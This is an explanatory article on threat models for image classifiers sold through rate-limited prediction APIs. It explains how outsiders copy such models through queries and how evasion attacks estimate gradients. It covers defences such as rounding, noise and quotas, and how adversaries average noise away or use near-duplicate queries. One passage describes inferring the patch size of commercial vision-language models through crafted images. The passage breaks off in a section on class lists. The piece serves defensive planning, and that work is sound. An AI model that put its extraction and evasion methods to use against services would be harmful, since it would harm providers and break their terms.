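# Threat model for an image classifier offered only through a rate-limited prediction API

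## The classifier, its prediction API and the parts of a threat model

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or kinds of road sign. Many companies run classifiers on their own cloud servers and sell the predictions. A customer's program sends an image through an interface called a prediction API (application programming interface), and the server runs the classifier on the image and returns a prediction. Customers never receive the classifier itself, so the company can keep charging for each prediction.

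An outsider can also slowly copy the classifier through its prediction API. Each answer reveals a little about how the model behaves, and someone who collects enough answers can build a model that behaves much the same. This is called extraction, or model stealing. Companies that worry about it limit the number of images a customer may send. They also write a threat model, which states what they want to protect, from whom, and what they assume that adversary wants, knows, can do and cannot do. Whether the threat model is any good depends on what the classifier computes and which of the resulting numbers the API returns.

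### From pixels to a label

To a computer a colour image is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size in research, that makes 150,528 numbers. Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which push the list through a stack of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write a layer as a linear step followed by a fixed non-linear one:

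output = g(A · input + b)

Here A is a table of numbers that multiplies the input, and b is a list of numbers to add. Training sets both, and together they are usually called the weights. The function g needs no training. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Image networks use fewer weights by having convolutional layers, which slide one small table, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole picture.

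The architecture is the type, number and size of the network's layers and how they connect. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes, so anyone who has both has the model. The hidden activations are the values the network computes between its input and output.

The last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A formula named softmax turns the logits z₁ to zₙ of n classes into probabilities that add up to one:

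pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%, and the label is "cat", the class with the highest probability. Logits and probabilities both count as scores.

Training finds the network's weights. It starts from random weights, runs labelled images through the network, and measures the error, which is larger when the correct classes receive less probability. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Training shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. Gradients with respect to the pixels show how to alter an image to raise or lower a given score. Computing either kind of gradient directly requires the weights.

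### What crosses the API

The API takes an image and returns an answer, and the company decides how much that answer contains. Jagielski and colleagues list the options from least to most information: the winning label alone (label-only access), the label with its score, the few highest scores, the probabilities of all classes, or all the logits. Under every option, the weights, hidden activations, gradients and training images stay on the server.

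Outsiders who can choose the inputs and see only the outputs have black-box access. The term can be confusing because people also use it to describe what the adversary knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "black-box" only for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, "white-box" for those with full knowledge, and "gray-box" for those in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. That gray-box attacker may still have access only through the public API, so it is useful to record access and knowledge separately.

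### Open queries, confidential model

A company that sells predictions wants many people to query its model but doesn't want anyone to obtain the model itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) named this conflict in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and showed how serious it is by extracting models from the commercial services of BigML and Amazon.

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model with one weight per input number plus a constant. It computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can recover the sum by computing log(p / (1 − p)), so each query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With d input numbers there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, regardless of how much data the model was trained on.

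With several classes the equations are no longer linear, but a standard optimiser solves them. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model that recognises handwritten digits from 64 numbers per image. The extraction took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. BigML's model was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a branching series of tests. They used the confidence values to tell the tree's branches apart, which took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested.

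These were small models, and the researchers had trained them in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, run locally, with better than 99.9% agreement, using 11,125 queries, or five per unknown. That ratio is not a safe guide for a modern image classifier. Jagielski and colleagues attacked one with 193 million weights, for which five queries per weight would come to nearly a billion, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that such equation systems become increasingly hard to set up and solve for deep networks. The conflict itself does carry over. Removing the scores eases it but doesn't end it, since Tramèr and colleagues still extracted close copies from labels alone, using up to 100 times as many queries.

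### Three standards for a copy

Extraction means using a model's outputs to build a copy of it or to recover its weights. The model under attack is called the target. There are three common standards for how good the copy must be, and they differ enough that a claim about extraction means little unless the reader knows which standard applies.

Accuracy compares the copy with the truth:

accuracy = (test images to which the copy gives the correct class) / (all test images)

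Agreement, which the literature calls fidelity, compares the copy with the target, mistakes included:

agreement = (test images to which copy and target give the same class) / (all test images)

Exact equivalence drops the test set and demands the same output everywhere:

copy(x) = target(x) for every possible input x

A copy and a target that are each 90% accurate agree on only 80% of images if they err on entirely different ones, and on 100% if they make identical mistakes. Accuracy and agreement also diverged in practice when Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, copied commercial services that classify facial expressions. Of the sets of face photographs they tried against Amazon's service, the one that produced the highest agreement also produced the lowest accuracy.

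Whether accuracy or agreement with the target matters more depends on the adversary's goal. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the adversary wants a working model without paying for it, from reconnaissance, where the adversary uses the copy to practise a later attack on the target. A thief needs only accuracy and would prefer a copy that corrects the target's mistakes, while an adversary doing reconnaissance often needs the copy to reproduce them. Agreement also depends on the test images. It is easiest to reach on relevant images, meaning images from the same kind of source as the target's training data, and a copy that agrees well on those may agree poorly on random noise.

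An adversary who reproduces the classifier's function exactly does not necessarily have the same weights. For example, a ReLU unit might multiply its input by 3, and the next layer might multiply the unit's output by 2. If the 3 becomes 6 and the 2 becomes 1, the network computes exactly what it did before. An adversary cannot distinguish the two versions with any set of queries, and so can at most recover one of a large family of networks that behave identically, which is as good as the original for nearly every purpose.

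Nor can anyone confirm equivalence by trying all the inputs: the count of possible 224-by-224 images has more than 360,000 digits. Jagielski and colleagues prove that even with both sets of weights in hand, testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. (NIST reports this as a proof that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard. The theorem concerns the test.)

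### Three things that extraction is not

An adversary who breaks into the server and downloads the weight file gets a better copy of the model than any extraction would give. This is ordinary theft, and query limits cannot prevent it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) defines the extraction adversary as one who can query the deployed model but has no privileged access to the model file or the training environment.

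Distillation is harder to separate from an attack because the two can be technically identical. Distillation trains a "student" model to minimise the average difference between its outputs and those of a "teacher", and Liang and colleagues' basic attack did this with a commercial API as the teacher. The difference is whether the teacher's owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models, but accuses three rivals of using it on Anthropic's model in breach of its terms. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many providers forbid the practice in their terms of service. The images a server receives do not show whether they are being used for permitted distillation or an attack.

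Evasion is the search for an image that the model gets wrong, often a normal picture with changes too faint for a person to notice. The adversary doesn't need a copy of the model, though having one helps because the adversary can compute gradients on it and then try the resulting image on the target. According to NIST, recent methods that attack the target directly typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a query cap tight enough to frustrate extraction may do nothing to stop evasion. A threat model should therefore address extraction and evasion separately.

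### The parts of a threat model, with an example

The European standards body ETSI, in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines threat modelling as a process for identifying and addressing threats while a system is in design and development. The threat model is the document this process produces. Published threat models for model extraction tend to have similar parts. Liang and colleagues, for instance, set out the adversary's objective (a copy that approximates the target), knowledge (little about the target, plus a collection of unlabelled images) and capability (any query, real or synthetic, up to a budget). A company defending a product also has to name the asset it is protecting and state what it rules out.

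The table fills in these parts for an invented service. All its terms are stipulated; they describe no real company.

| Part | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the company wants to protect | A classifier trained on 60,000 labelled images |
| Goal | What the adversary wants | A copy to use instead of paying |
| Knowledge | What the adversary has learned beforehand | The architecture, but not the weights |
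| Capabilities | What the adversary can do | Send any image, read the answer, train models on its own machines |
| Exclusions | What the adversary cannot do at all | Enter the server, or read weights, hidden activations or gradients |
| Limits | How much of a permitted thing the adversary can do | 10 queries a second and 100,000 a month per account, at $1 per 1,000 |

The example leaves open whether the API returns scores or only labels, because attacks differ greatly between the two cases. "Any image" includes machine-generated images, and an extraction attack that uses no real images is called data-free.

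A rate limit caps queries per second, and a quota caps queries per month. In the example, the quota is much the tighter limit on a customer's monthly total. The rate limit of ten queries a second would alone allow about 26 million queries in a 30-day month, while the quota allows 100,000, which a customer could use up in a little under three hours for $100. The rate limit would not have slowed the attack on Amazon, which ran at roughly ten queries a second.

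### Assumptions and the controls behind them

Most threat models for extraction assume that the adversary makes at most B queries, where B is the query budget, the total over the whole attack. The quota is a control on the server that limits each account to 100,000 images a month. An adversary with five accounts and four months can make two million queries without exceeding the quota on any account. To derive B from the quota, the company also needs to know how many accounts one adversary can hold and how long the attack remains worth pursuing.

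The rate limit can also be weaker than its description. Tramèr and colleagues found that the services they reviewed accepted batch requests, which contain many inputs in one message. A limiter that counts messages would treat such a batch as a single query.

Researchers give two reasons for assuming a query budget. Zhao and colleagues mention both rate limits and cost, while Liang and colleagues rely on the per-query price. A rate limit, if it works, holds every adversary to the same number of queries regardless of wealth, but a price doesn't stop anyone willing to pay it.

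The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives access rate limits as an example of a control against attacks through an API, but NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits. A company can therefore be right to install a limit even though it would be wrong to write down B as if the limit guaranteed it.

Some assumptions need no control. If the company assumes that the adversary knows the architecture and is wrong, it is safer than it thought. Assumptions that limit what the adversary knows or can do need backing. The assumption that the adversary does not know the weights depends both on whatever protects the weight file and on extraction being hard. No control backs the assumed compute budget, which is the total computing the adversary can do on its own machines, because the company cannot control what an outsider rents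 or owns.

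## What the adversary may do: send images and read the answers

The example threat model lets the adversary "send any image, read the answer", which is roughly what people mean by black-box access. This description is too vague to plan a defense around. One company might return every logit for any file at once, while another accepts only photographs and returns a single word. Both grant black-box access, but the first reveals far more. Vassilev's slides on NIST's 2025 taxonomy list query access as a single capability, alongside control over the training set or the source code. A provider has to specify which images the server accepts, whether the adversary can choose later images based on earlier answers, and how much each answer contains.

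### Any image, or only photographs

Unless the company builds a filter, the server classifies any image it can read, even random static. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) defines an ideal API as one that responds to every well-formed query.

Assuming that the adversary sends only natural images would rule out data-free attacks, but the assumption needs a control that can tell photographs from imitations. Such a control is hard to build against evasion, because the adversary is trying to make an altered image look unaltered. It may also fail to detect extraction. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) assumes an adversary with plenty of relevant images and points out that detectors looking for out-of-place queries are futile in that case. A filter may still be worth having, but it is safer to assume that the adversary can send any image the server accepts.

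Services also often crop, resize or recompress an image before passing it to the network. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single step of this kind made the best label-only evasion attacks up to seven times less effective. If the server shrinks a photograph from 1,000 pixels across to 224, many small changes to the original vanish, and the adversary wastes queries testing them. However, Sitawarin and colleagues also found that the attack can recover much of its strength once the adversary knows what the step is.

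### Choosing the next image after seeing the last answer

Some adversaries choose all their images before sending any. In Ullah and Khojasteh's main experiments, the adversary sends each of 50,000 images once, saves the answers and trains a copy on them. This attack would work even if the company returned all its answers in one batch overnight.

An adaptive adversary uses early answers to choose later queries. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* describes adaptive extraction, in which the adversary trains a rough copy of the classifier, finds inputs on which the copy is uncertain, and uses the remaining queries on those inputs. This makes a small number of queries more effective, but extraction is possible without it.

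Evasion attacks on the API itself usually can't. Many of them estimate the gradient, which the server never returns, by nudging the image and watching a score. One common estimate is

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nh) · Σ [P(x + h·uᵢ) − P(x − h·uᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here x is the image, P is the score of the class the adversary wants, each of the n patterns uᵢ is random noise, and h is a small number that keeps the noise faint. For each pattern, the adversary queries the image once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. If the score is higher with the pattern added, the estimate shifts towards that pattern. After n patterns, the adversary moves the image a small step in the estimated direction and repeats the process from the new image, so each round depends on the answers from the round before.

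A company could prevent adaptive queries, where the adversary chooses each image after seeing earlier answers, only by withholding all answers until the customer had submitted every image. Few products would be viable with that restriction. Unless the service works that way, the threat model should assume the adversary can make adaptive queries.

### The three restricted settings of 2018

The usual terms for weaker kinds of black-box access come from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts from an adversary who can submit any input and see the probabilities of all classes, then restricts that adversary in three ways.

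*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes three settings. In the query-limited setting, lack of time or money limits how many queries the adversary can make. For example, Clarifai's nudity detector charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400. In the partial-information setting, the adversary sees scores only for the top few classes, and the scores need not be true probabilities. Google Cloud Vision, for instance, returned "confidence scores" that didn't add up to one, for a list of labels whose length varied from image to image. In the label-only setting, the adversary sees no scores, only a single label or an ordered list of labels, as in a photo app that tags pictures. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* covered the single-label case at about the same time.

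The query limit restricts how many answers the adversary gets, while the other two settings restrict what each answer contains. An API can easily be both query-limited and label-only, so a threat model should specify both the number of queries allowed and what the API returns for each one.

Ilyas and colleagues then built an evasion attack for each setting. With all the probabilities, they used the gradient estimate above. With partial information, they started from a picture of the class they wanted and moved it gradually towards the original photograph, keeping the wanted class in the reply throughout. With labels only, they added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the classifier still returned the wanted label, as a rough measure of its confidence.

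Ilyas and colleagues tested attacks using three kinds of answer on a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The adversary had to produce a specific wrong label with only small changes to the pixels. With all probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. With the label alone, it succeeded on 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million. Under the example quota of 100,000 queries a month, a single account would need 27 months to make that many queries for one image. Ilyas and colleagues also got Google Cloud Vision to label a photograph of skiers "dog", although they didn't know the full list of classes.

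The query counts are old and apply to evasion, so they are a poor guide to how many queries extraction needs. The definitions also apply to extraction because both attacks use the same access.

### What a survey of 164 attacks found

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box evasion attacks on image classifiers by four assumptions: whether the adversary can query the target before the final attempt, what the API returns, and the quality and the quantity of the data the adversary starts with. It distinguishes between APIs that return a label, the top few scores, or all the scores.

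Their no-query category makes sense for evasion, where an adversary can prepare an image on another model and hope that it works on the target. Extraction requires queries, because the adversary learns from the target's answers. A threat model for extraction therefore needs to separate fixed queries from adaptive ones, which their scheme groups together under interactive access.

The survey found only one attack, the partial-information attack of 2018, that explicitly targeted APIs that return the top few scores, although Suya and colleagues think this is the most likely arrangement for deployed classifiers. They built a second attack for this setting by adapting a strong method that normally needs all the scores. It clearly outperformed the 2018 attack but usually did worse than a label-only attack, which ignores the scores.

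An adversary who receives a label and a score can ignore the score, so a top-three API can't be harder to attack than a label-only one. Published attacks on top-three APIs perform poorly only because few people have worked on the problem. A company that returns three scores should assume the adversary will use whichever known attack needs the fewest queries, among all those that use any part of its reply.

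Suya and colleagues also found faults in how researchers measure attacks, and nearly all of these faults make attacks look weaker than they are. One paper reported that its new attack, which used four ready-made models, needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for an older attack that used none. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four models, its average fell to 117. Other papers stop every attack after a fixed number of steps on the adversary's own machine. One attack that succeeded less than 20% of the time under such a limit reached nearly 80% when it ran longer, and it still finished sooner than a rival attack that stayed within the limit. Researchers also favour easy tests, such as causing any error instead of a chosen one, where every attack does well and the differences between them disappear.

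A published query count shows that an adversary can succeed with that many queries, but fewer might be enough.

### One photograph, three replies

For example, a classifier for six dog breeds might give a photograph logits of 5.0 for husky, 4.2 for malamute, 2.0 for Samoyed, 1.5 for Akita, 0.0 for collie and −2.0 for pug. The table shows three replies the API might return and what an adversary can work out from each about the gap between the husky and malamute logits, which is 0.8.

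| Reply | What the API returns | Husky's lead over malamute |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | husky 65.063%, malamute 29.235%, Samoyed 3.239%, Akita 1.965%, collie 0.438%, pug 0.059% | 0.80 |
| Rounded top three | husky 65%, malamute 29%, Samoyed 3% | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Label | husky | more than 0 |

If the API returns all the softmax probabilities, the adversary can compute the difference between any two logits, because log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. The adversary can't recover a constant added to all six logits, but that constant doesn't change any prediction, so returning precise probabilities reveals almost as much as returning the logits.

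Rounding to whole percentages hides small differences between scores. Husky's lead over Samoyed could be anything from 2.9 to 3.3, and the other three breeds total between 1.5% and 4.5%, in an unknown order. Rounding also makes gradients harder to estimate. If a small change to the image moves husky from 65.1% to 65.3%, the adversary sees 65% both times and has to use larger changes or more queries. The label alone reveals only that husky scored higher than five other breeds, which is at most 2.6 bits of information.

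Honest customers also lose information each time the reply is cut down. Suppose a kennel knows from a dog's papers that it isn't a husky. With all the probabilities, the kennel can remove husky and rescale the rest, which puts malamute at 84%. With the rounded top three it gets 83%, which is just as useful. With only the label, it learns nothing about malamute and can't pick out doubtful photographs to send to a human, because a 65% husky and a 99.9% husky look the same. Someone screening for pugs, however, already loses information when the reply stops at three breeds. Suya and colleagues doubt that ordinary customers would want scores for all of the tens of thousands of labels that a service like Google's can assign. Most customers seem to lose little when a long list is cut to the top few scores and rounded, but they lose much more when the last score is removed.

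For most photographs, the probabilities add little to the label, because trained classifiers tend to give the top class a probability near 100%. Ullah and Khojasteh measured this top probability on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The median was above 99.999% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on CIFAR-100, so a rounded reply for a typical image would be "100%" or "99%". When their adversary had relevant images, copies of the classifier trained on labels alone were about as accurate as copies trained on all the probabilities.

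The decimal places can, however, help an adversary train a more accurate copy. Dividing the logits by a number larger than one before softmax spreads the probabilities out, so a copy trained on them can learn more from the small differences among the losing classes. When Ullah and Khojasteh divided a CIFAR-100 classifier's logits by four before serving its answers, the copy's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. An adversary who receives unrounded probabilities can take their logarithms and do the same division. Rounding prevents this for most images and barely affects honest users.

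### Noise for suspicious accounts

A company can also keep returning scores but make them less reliable. Zhao and colleagues call this output perturbation, meaning that the server changes the prediction or the scores before it replies. *JudgeStealer* (2026) mentions clipping, randomised rounding and calibrated noise as methods.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose altering scores only for accounts that a detector has flagged. They reason that blocking is a blunt response when heavy honest use and extraction look alike. If a mistakenly flagged customer loses some accuracy rather than the whole account, the company can flag more readily.

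For a flagged account the server adds a random number to each logit before softmax:

z′ₖ = zₖ + εₖ, with each εₖ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Choosing σ is harder than it looks, because logits have different scales in different networks. To bring two ImageNet classifiers down to 50% accuracy, Wang and colleagues needed a σ of 4.32 for one and 2.47 for the other. They therefore measure the gap between the top two logits on each of a set of validation images, take the median gap S, and express the noise relative to it:

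v = σ² / S²

At v = 1, the typical noise on a logit is as large as the typical gap between first and second place. Suppose the dog classifier has a median gap of 4 and the company sets σ to 2, so v = 0.25. In the photograph above, where husky leads by 0.8, malamute overtakes it about 39% of the time. When the lead is 4, the runner-up overtakes about 8% of the time. So the noise mostly changes answers the classifier was already unsure of.

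On this scale accuracy falls along a similar curve for every network they tried. It stays flat while the noise is small, drops steeply and then levels off near chance:

share of accuracy above chance that remains = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v / v₅₀)^p)

The constants c, v₅₀ and p come from a fit to validation images. The company picks the accuracy it wants flagged accounts to receive, solves for v and multiplies v by S² to get the variance. Across 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, accuracy was within 1.1% of the target on average and always within 5%.

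The extraction test used a classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. The adversary queried it once with each of the 25,000 images in the other half, and trained three copies with different architectures.

| Share of accuracy the company keeps for flagged accounts | Accuracy of the API's answers | Accuracy of the three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7%, 61.0%, 60.1% |
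| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8%, 59.5%, 60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2%, 55.1%, 56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3%, 50.2%, 51.5% |

In the last row, all three copies are more accurate than the service they came from, because training on many images averages away part of the noise without any special effort by the adversary. The defence lowered the service's accuracy by 16.8 points and the copies' accuracy by between 8.6 and 10.8. Under the break-even test that Ullah and Khojasteh propose, a defence that lowers both accuracies equally is no better than deploying a worse model. *Caliber* fails that test by a fair margin.

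The defence distorts the scores only for flagged accounts, so its poor trade-off hardly matters if nearly all of them belong to adversaries. It therefore depends entirely on the detector, which *Caliber* doesn't supply, and an adversary whom the detector misses gets undistorted scores. Honest customers flagged by mistake notice nothing until a label flips if they read only labels, but those who use all the scores get distorted numbers even at mild settings.

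### Averaging the noise away

The obvious counter is to send the same image many times. If the server draws fresh noise for each query, the average of M replies has a noise variance of σ²/M, so the adversary faces an effective noise level of v/M instead of v. Wang and colleagues prove that no other method of combining the replies does better in the worst case. An adversary who can tolerate a noise level of v_use therefore needs

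M ≥ v / v_use

queries for that image. With v at 0.25 and a tolerable level of 0.025, that makes ten queries per image. A set of 50,000 images then takes 500,000 queries, and at the example price of $1 per 1,000 the bill rises from $50 to $500.

In a test at the 75% setting, a copy trained on single replies reached 50.0%. Averaging four replies per image raised that to 56.9%, and averaging 16 raised it to 60.4%, close to the 60.5% reached by a copy trained on clean scores. The company can block exact repeats by deriving the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same noise. With this defense, a copy trained on 16 repeats per image reached only 50.3%. But Wang and colleagues concede that a determined adversary can send near-duplicates instead. If the server derives the noise from the exact file, changing one pixel is enough, and the adversary again needs about M queries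 per image.

It is tempting to put v/v_use into the threat model as the factor by which noise multiplies the cost of extraction. Wang and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Their proof covers the recovery of one image's clean logits from repeated queries on that image. An adversary building a copy doesn't need clean logits for any particular image, and can pool what it learns across thousands of different ones. They say plainly that a lower bound on the number of queries for extraction as a whole remains an open problem. The 16-fold cost in their test is a measurement of one attack on one classifier, and a cleverer attack might need less. (They do doubt that adaptive queries would help much. Those go to the images on which the classifier is least sure, and on the least certain fifth of CIFAR-100 images the noise flipped 72.8% of labels, against 42.6% overall.)

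If the API returns only labels, the company can still add the noise internally so that it flips some of the labels. In the test, a copy trained on such labels reached 44.9%, compared with 60.5% for one trained on clean labels. When the adversary sent each image 64 times and used the most common label, the copy reached 56.0%. Honest customers cannot avoid the damage, because the label is the only output the noise can change.

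*ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh's own defence, avoids the loss of accuracy by never changing the top class. For each image, the server uses a small hidden network to estimate which changes to the probabilities would most harm a copy in training, then applies them as strongly as it can without changing that class. Copies trained on the altered probabilities lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. The changes depend only on the image, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating a query.

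If the API distorts its probabilities to hinder copying, the adversary can ignore them and train on the labels, which stay the same. On CIFAR-100, a copy trained this way reaches 47.0% accuracy, compared with 47.3% for one trained on the undefended scores. A company that returned only labels would limit the adversary to the same accuracy without giving distorted scores to customers who rely on them.

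## What the adversary is assumed to know: architecture, task and data

The example threat model assumes the adversary knows "the architecture, but not the weights". Many threat models do the same, and this is a sensible assumption about the architecture. But it omits the images the adversary already has, which in experiments affect a copy's accuracy far more than the details of the target's layers do.

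### Why concede the architecture

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs are hard to keep secret because many people handle them for years, and they are expensive to replace once they leak. A key is short, and its users can change it quickly. Most civilian cryptography now relies on published algorithms.

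A classifier's architecture corresponds to the design of a cryptosystem, and its weights correspond to the key. Architectures are hard to keep secret because engineers change jobs and give talks. They can also be guessed. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that a few architectures account for most deployed networks, and that inventing new ones is extremely difficult. An adversary who tried the half-dozen most popular architectures would have a fair chance of finding the right one.

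An adversary may also be able to infer the model's architecture through the API. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) describes a way to predict features of a network's architecture from only its inputs and outputs. *FBI* (2022) uses ordinary images to identify which of a set of known networks an API runs.

*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) used queries to infer the patch size of commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including versions of GPT and Claude. Most such models contain a vision transformer, a network that first cuts the image into small square patches. Hu and colleagues sent pictures of a coloured six-by-six grid and asked for the size of the grid. When each cell was a whole number of patches wide, the borders between cells fell between patches, and the model miscounted. As the cells grew, accuracy dropped at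 regular intervals, and the interval gave the patch size.

If the server first scales every picture to a fixed size, the interval gives only the number of patches across. If that number is 24, the server might be using 336 pixels with patches of 14, or 384 pixels with patches of 16. Hu and colleagues choose between such candidates by resizing the pictures to each size beforehand and checking which size changes the model's answers least. The method doesn't transfer directly to a dog-breed classifier, which can't count cells. But Hu and colleagues attribute its success to image models sharing so many conventions that only a few settings are left to tell apart, and that applies here too. The company should therefore assume the adversary knows its resizing and cropping steps as well as the architecture.

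Assuming that the adversary knows the architecture means that the defence has to work without relying on its secrecy. Providers can still withhold the architecture, as they often do, and they lose nothing by doing so. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption unrealistic, because a real provider would treat the architecture as a valuable asset and not disclose it. But the paper also recovers the architectures of convolutional networks through queries, so an adversary could learn the architecture even if the provider never disclosed it.

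A classifier's weights are harder to protect than a cipher's key. A cipher's designers try to ensure that nobody can work out the key from the outputs, while training only tries to make a classifier accurate. Carlini and colleagues say it would be deeply surprising if networks resisted a kind of attack that nobody designed them to resist. Replacing stolen weights also helps less than replacing a leaked key. A new key protects future messages, but a stolen copy of a classifier works as well as before even if the company retrains the original. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good guide to what the company should assume the adversary knows, but it offers no assurance that the weights are safe.

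### How much the layout leaves open

Carlini and colleagues write the architecture of a simple network as a row of numbers. For example, 10-10-10-1 takes ten input numbers, has two hidden layers of ten units each, and returns one number. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the network has

10 × 10 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 210

multiplying weights, plus 21 constants to add, one for each unit after the input. An adversary who knows the layout still has 231 numbers to find.

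If a network has 231 unknown parameters and each can take only ten values, there are 10²³¹ possible networks. Some are duplicates, because swapping units within a hidden layer doesn't change the output, but each network has at most 13 trillion such versions, which leaves more than 10²¹⁷ different ones. A 784-128-1 network, which takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, has 100,609 unknown parameters, and ResNet-18, a standard architecture for photographs, has about 11 million.

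So the layout on its own is nowhere near a copy. How much it helps depends on what the adversary does next.

### Imitating the target and recovering its weights

An adversary who only wants a model that behaves like the target can train any suitable network on the target's answers. In the *Caliber* test on CIFAR-100, copies with three different architectures finished within 1.3 points of each other when there was no noise. The copy's architecture also has little effect in attacks on commercial services. The target's size hardly matters either. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers of 18, 34 and 50 layers, and the attack worked almost equally well on all three.

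Recovering the exact weights is more like solving equations, and the adversary has to know where each unknown appears. Carlini and colleagues list knowledge of the architecture as a requirement, and attacks on convolutional networks also required it until Liu and colleagues removed the requirement this year.

Assuming that the adversary knows the architecture therefore greatly changes a company's assessment of weight recovery but barely changes its assessment of imitation. Most thieves would be content with imitation, for which a different kind of knowledge matters.

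### Relevant images

Shafran and colleagues measured how much a copy's accuracy depends on the images the adversary already has. Their main target, the 34-layer network, had an accuracy of 95.54% on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The simplest adversary in the study held a random share of those images, sent them to the target and trained a copy on its predictions. The copy reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the images and 92.09% with 50%.

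Three copies of the target were trained on different labels: one on all the target's probabilities, one on its top label alone, and one on the dataset's true labels, which don't involve the target. The three were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. An adversary with plenty of relevant images is in effect using the API as a labelling service. People could supply the same labels, and whether they would charge less depends on the price of a query.

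The results differ when relevant images are scarce. In another test, the adversary had a small share of the training images and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with either random noise or photographs of house numbers.

| Images sent to the target | Copy trained on labels | Copy trained on all probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of training images, plus noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% of training images, plus house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
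| 10% of training images, plus noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

House numbers help much more than noise does, even though they are unrelated to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Scores also help here, by as much as 20.8 points, so a company can't conclude that scores are harmless in general. They add almost nothing only when the adversary already has plenty of data. For an adversary with half the training images, extra material of any kind improved the copy by at most 1.4%.

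Unrelated queries, such as pictures of house numbers sent to a classifier that recognises cats, are useful only as long as the target behaves in the same simple way everywhere. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a classifier that divides a plane along a straight line. If the line continues unchanged outside the region that matters, two points anywhere are enough to find it. If it bends once on each side, the adversary needs at least six points, and with more bends it needs ten.

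A test of this on the real target replaced its answers with plausible wrong ones whenever its confidence was low. Most of the benefit of using unrelated images disappeared, and some copies ended up worse than copies made without them. The replacement was meant for measurement. As a defence, it would harm the target's own accuracy, which fell from 95.5% to 60.4% at one of the stricter settings.

A weakness of the study is that its adversary holds actual training images, which an outsider rarely would. Other images from the same source seem to work nearly as well. In the *Caliber* test, the target was not trained on the adversary's images, yet without noise the copies came within 4.3 points of the target. Images of other kinds can produce much worse copies. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attack on a tissue-slide classifier that was 85.72% accurate. The adversary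 sent everyday photographs and microscope images of another kind, and the copies reached only 35% to 40%.

### Making relevant images from a list of classes

The adversary will usually know the class list. Customers need to understand the labels, so the company either publishes them or returns them one at a time in its answers. This information used to be fairly harmless, because knowing that a classifier covers 200 species of bird didn't give the adversary pictures of those birds.

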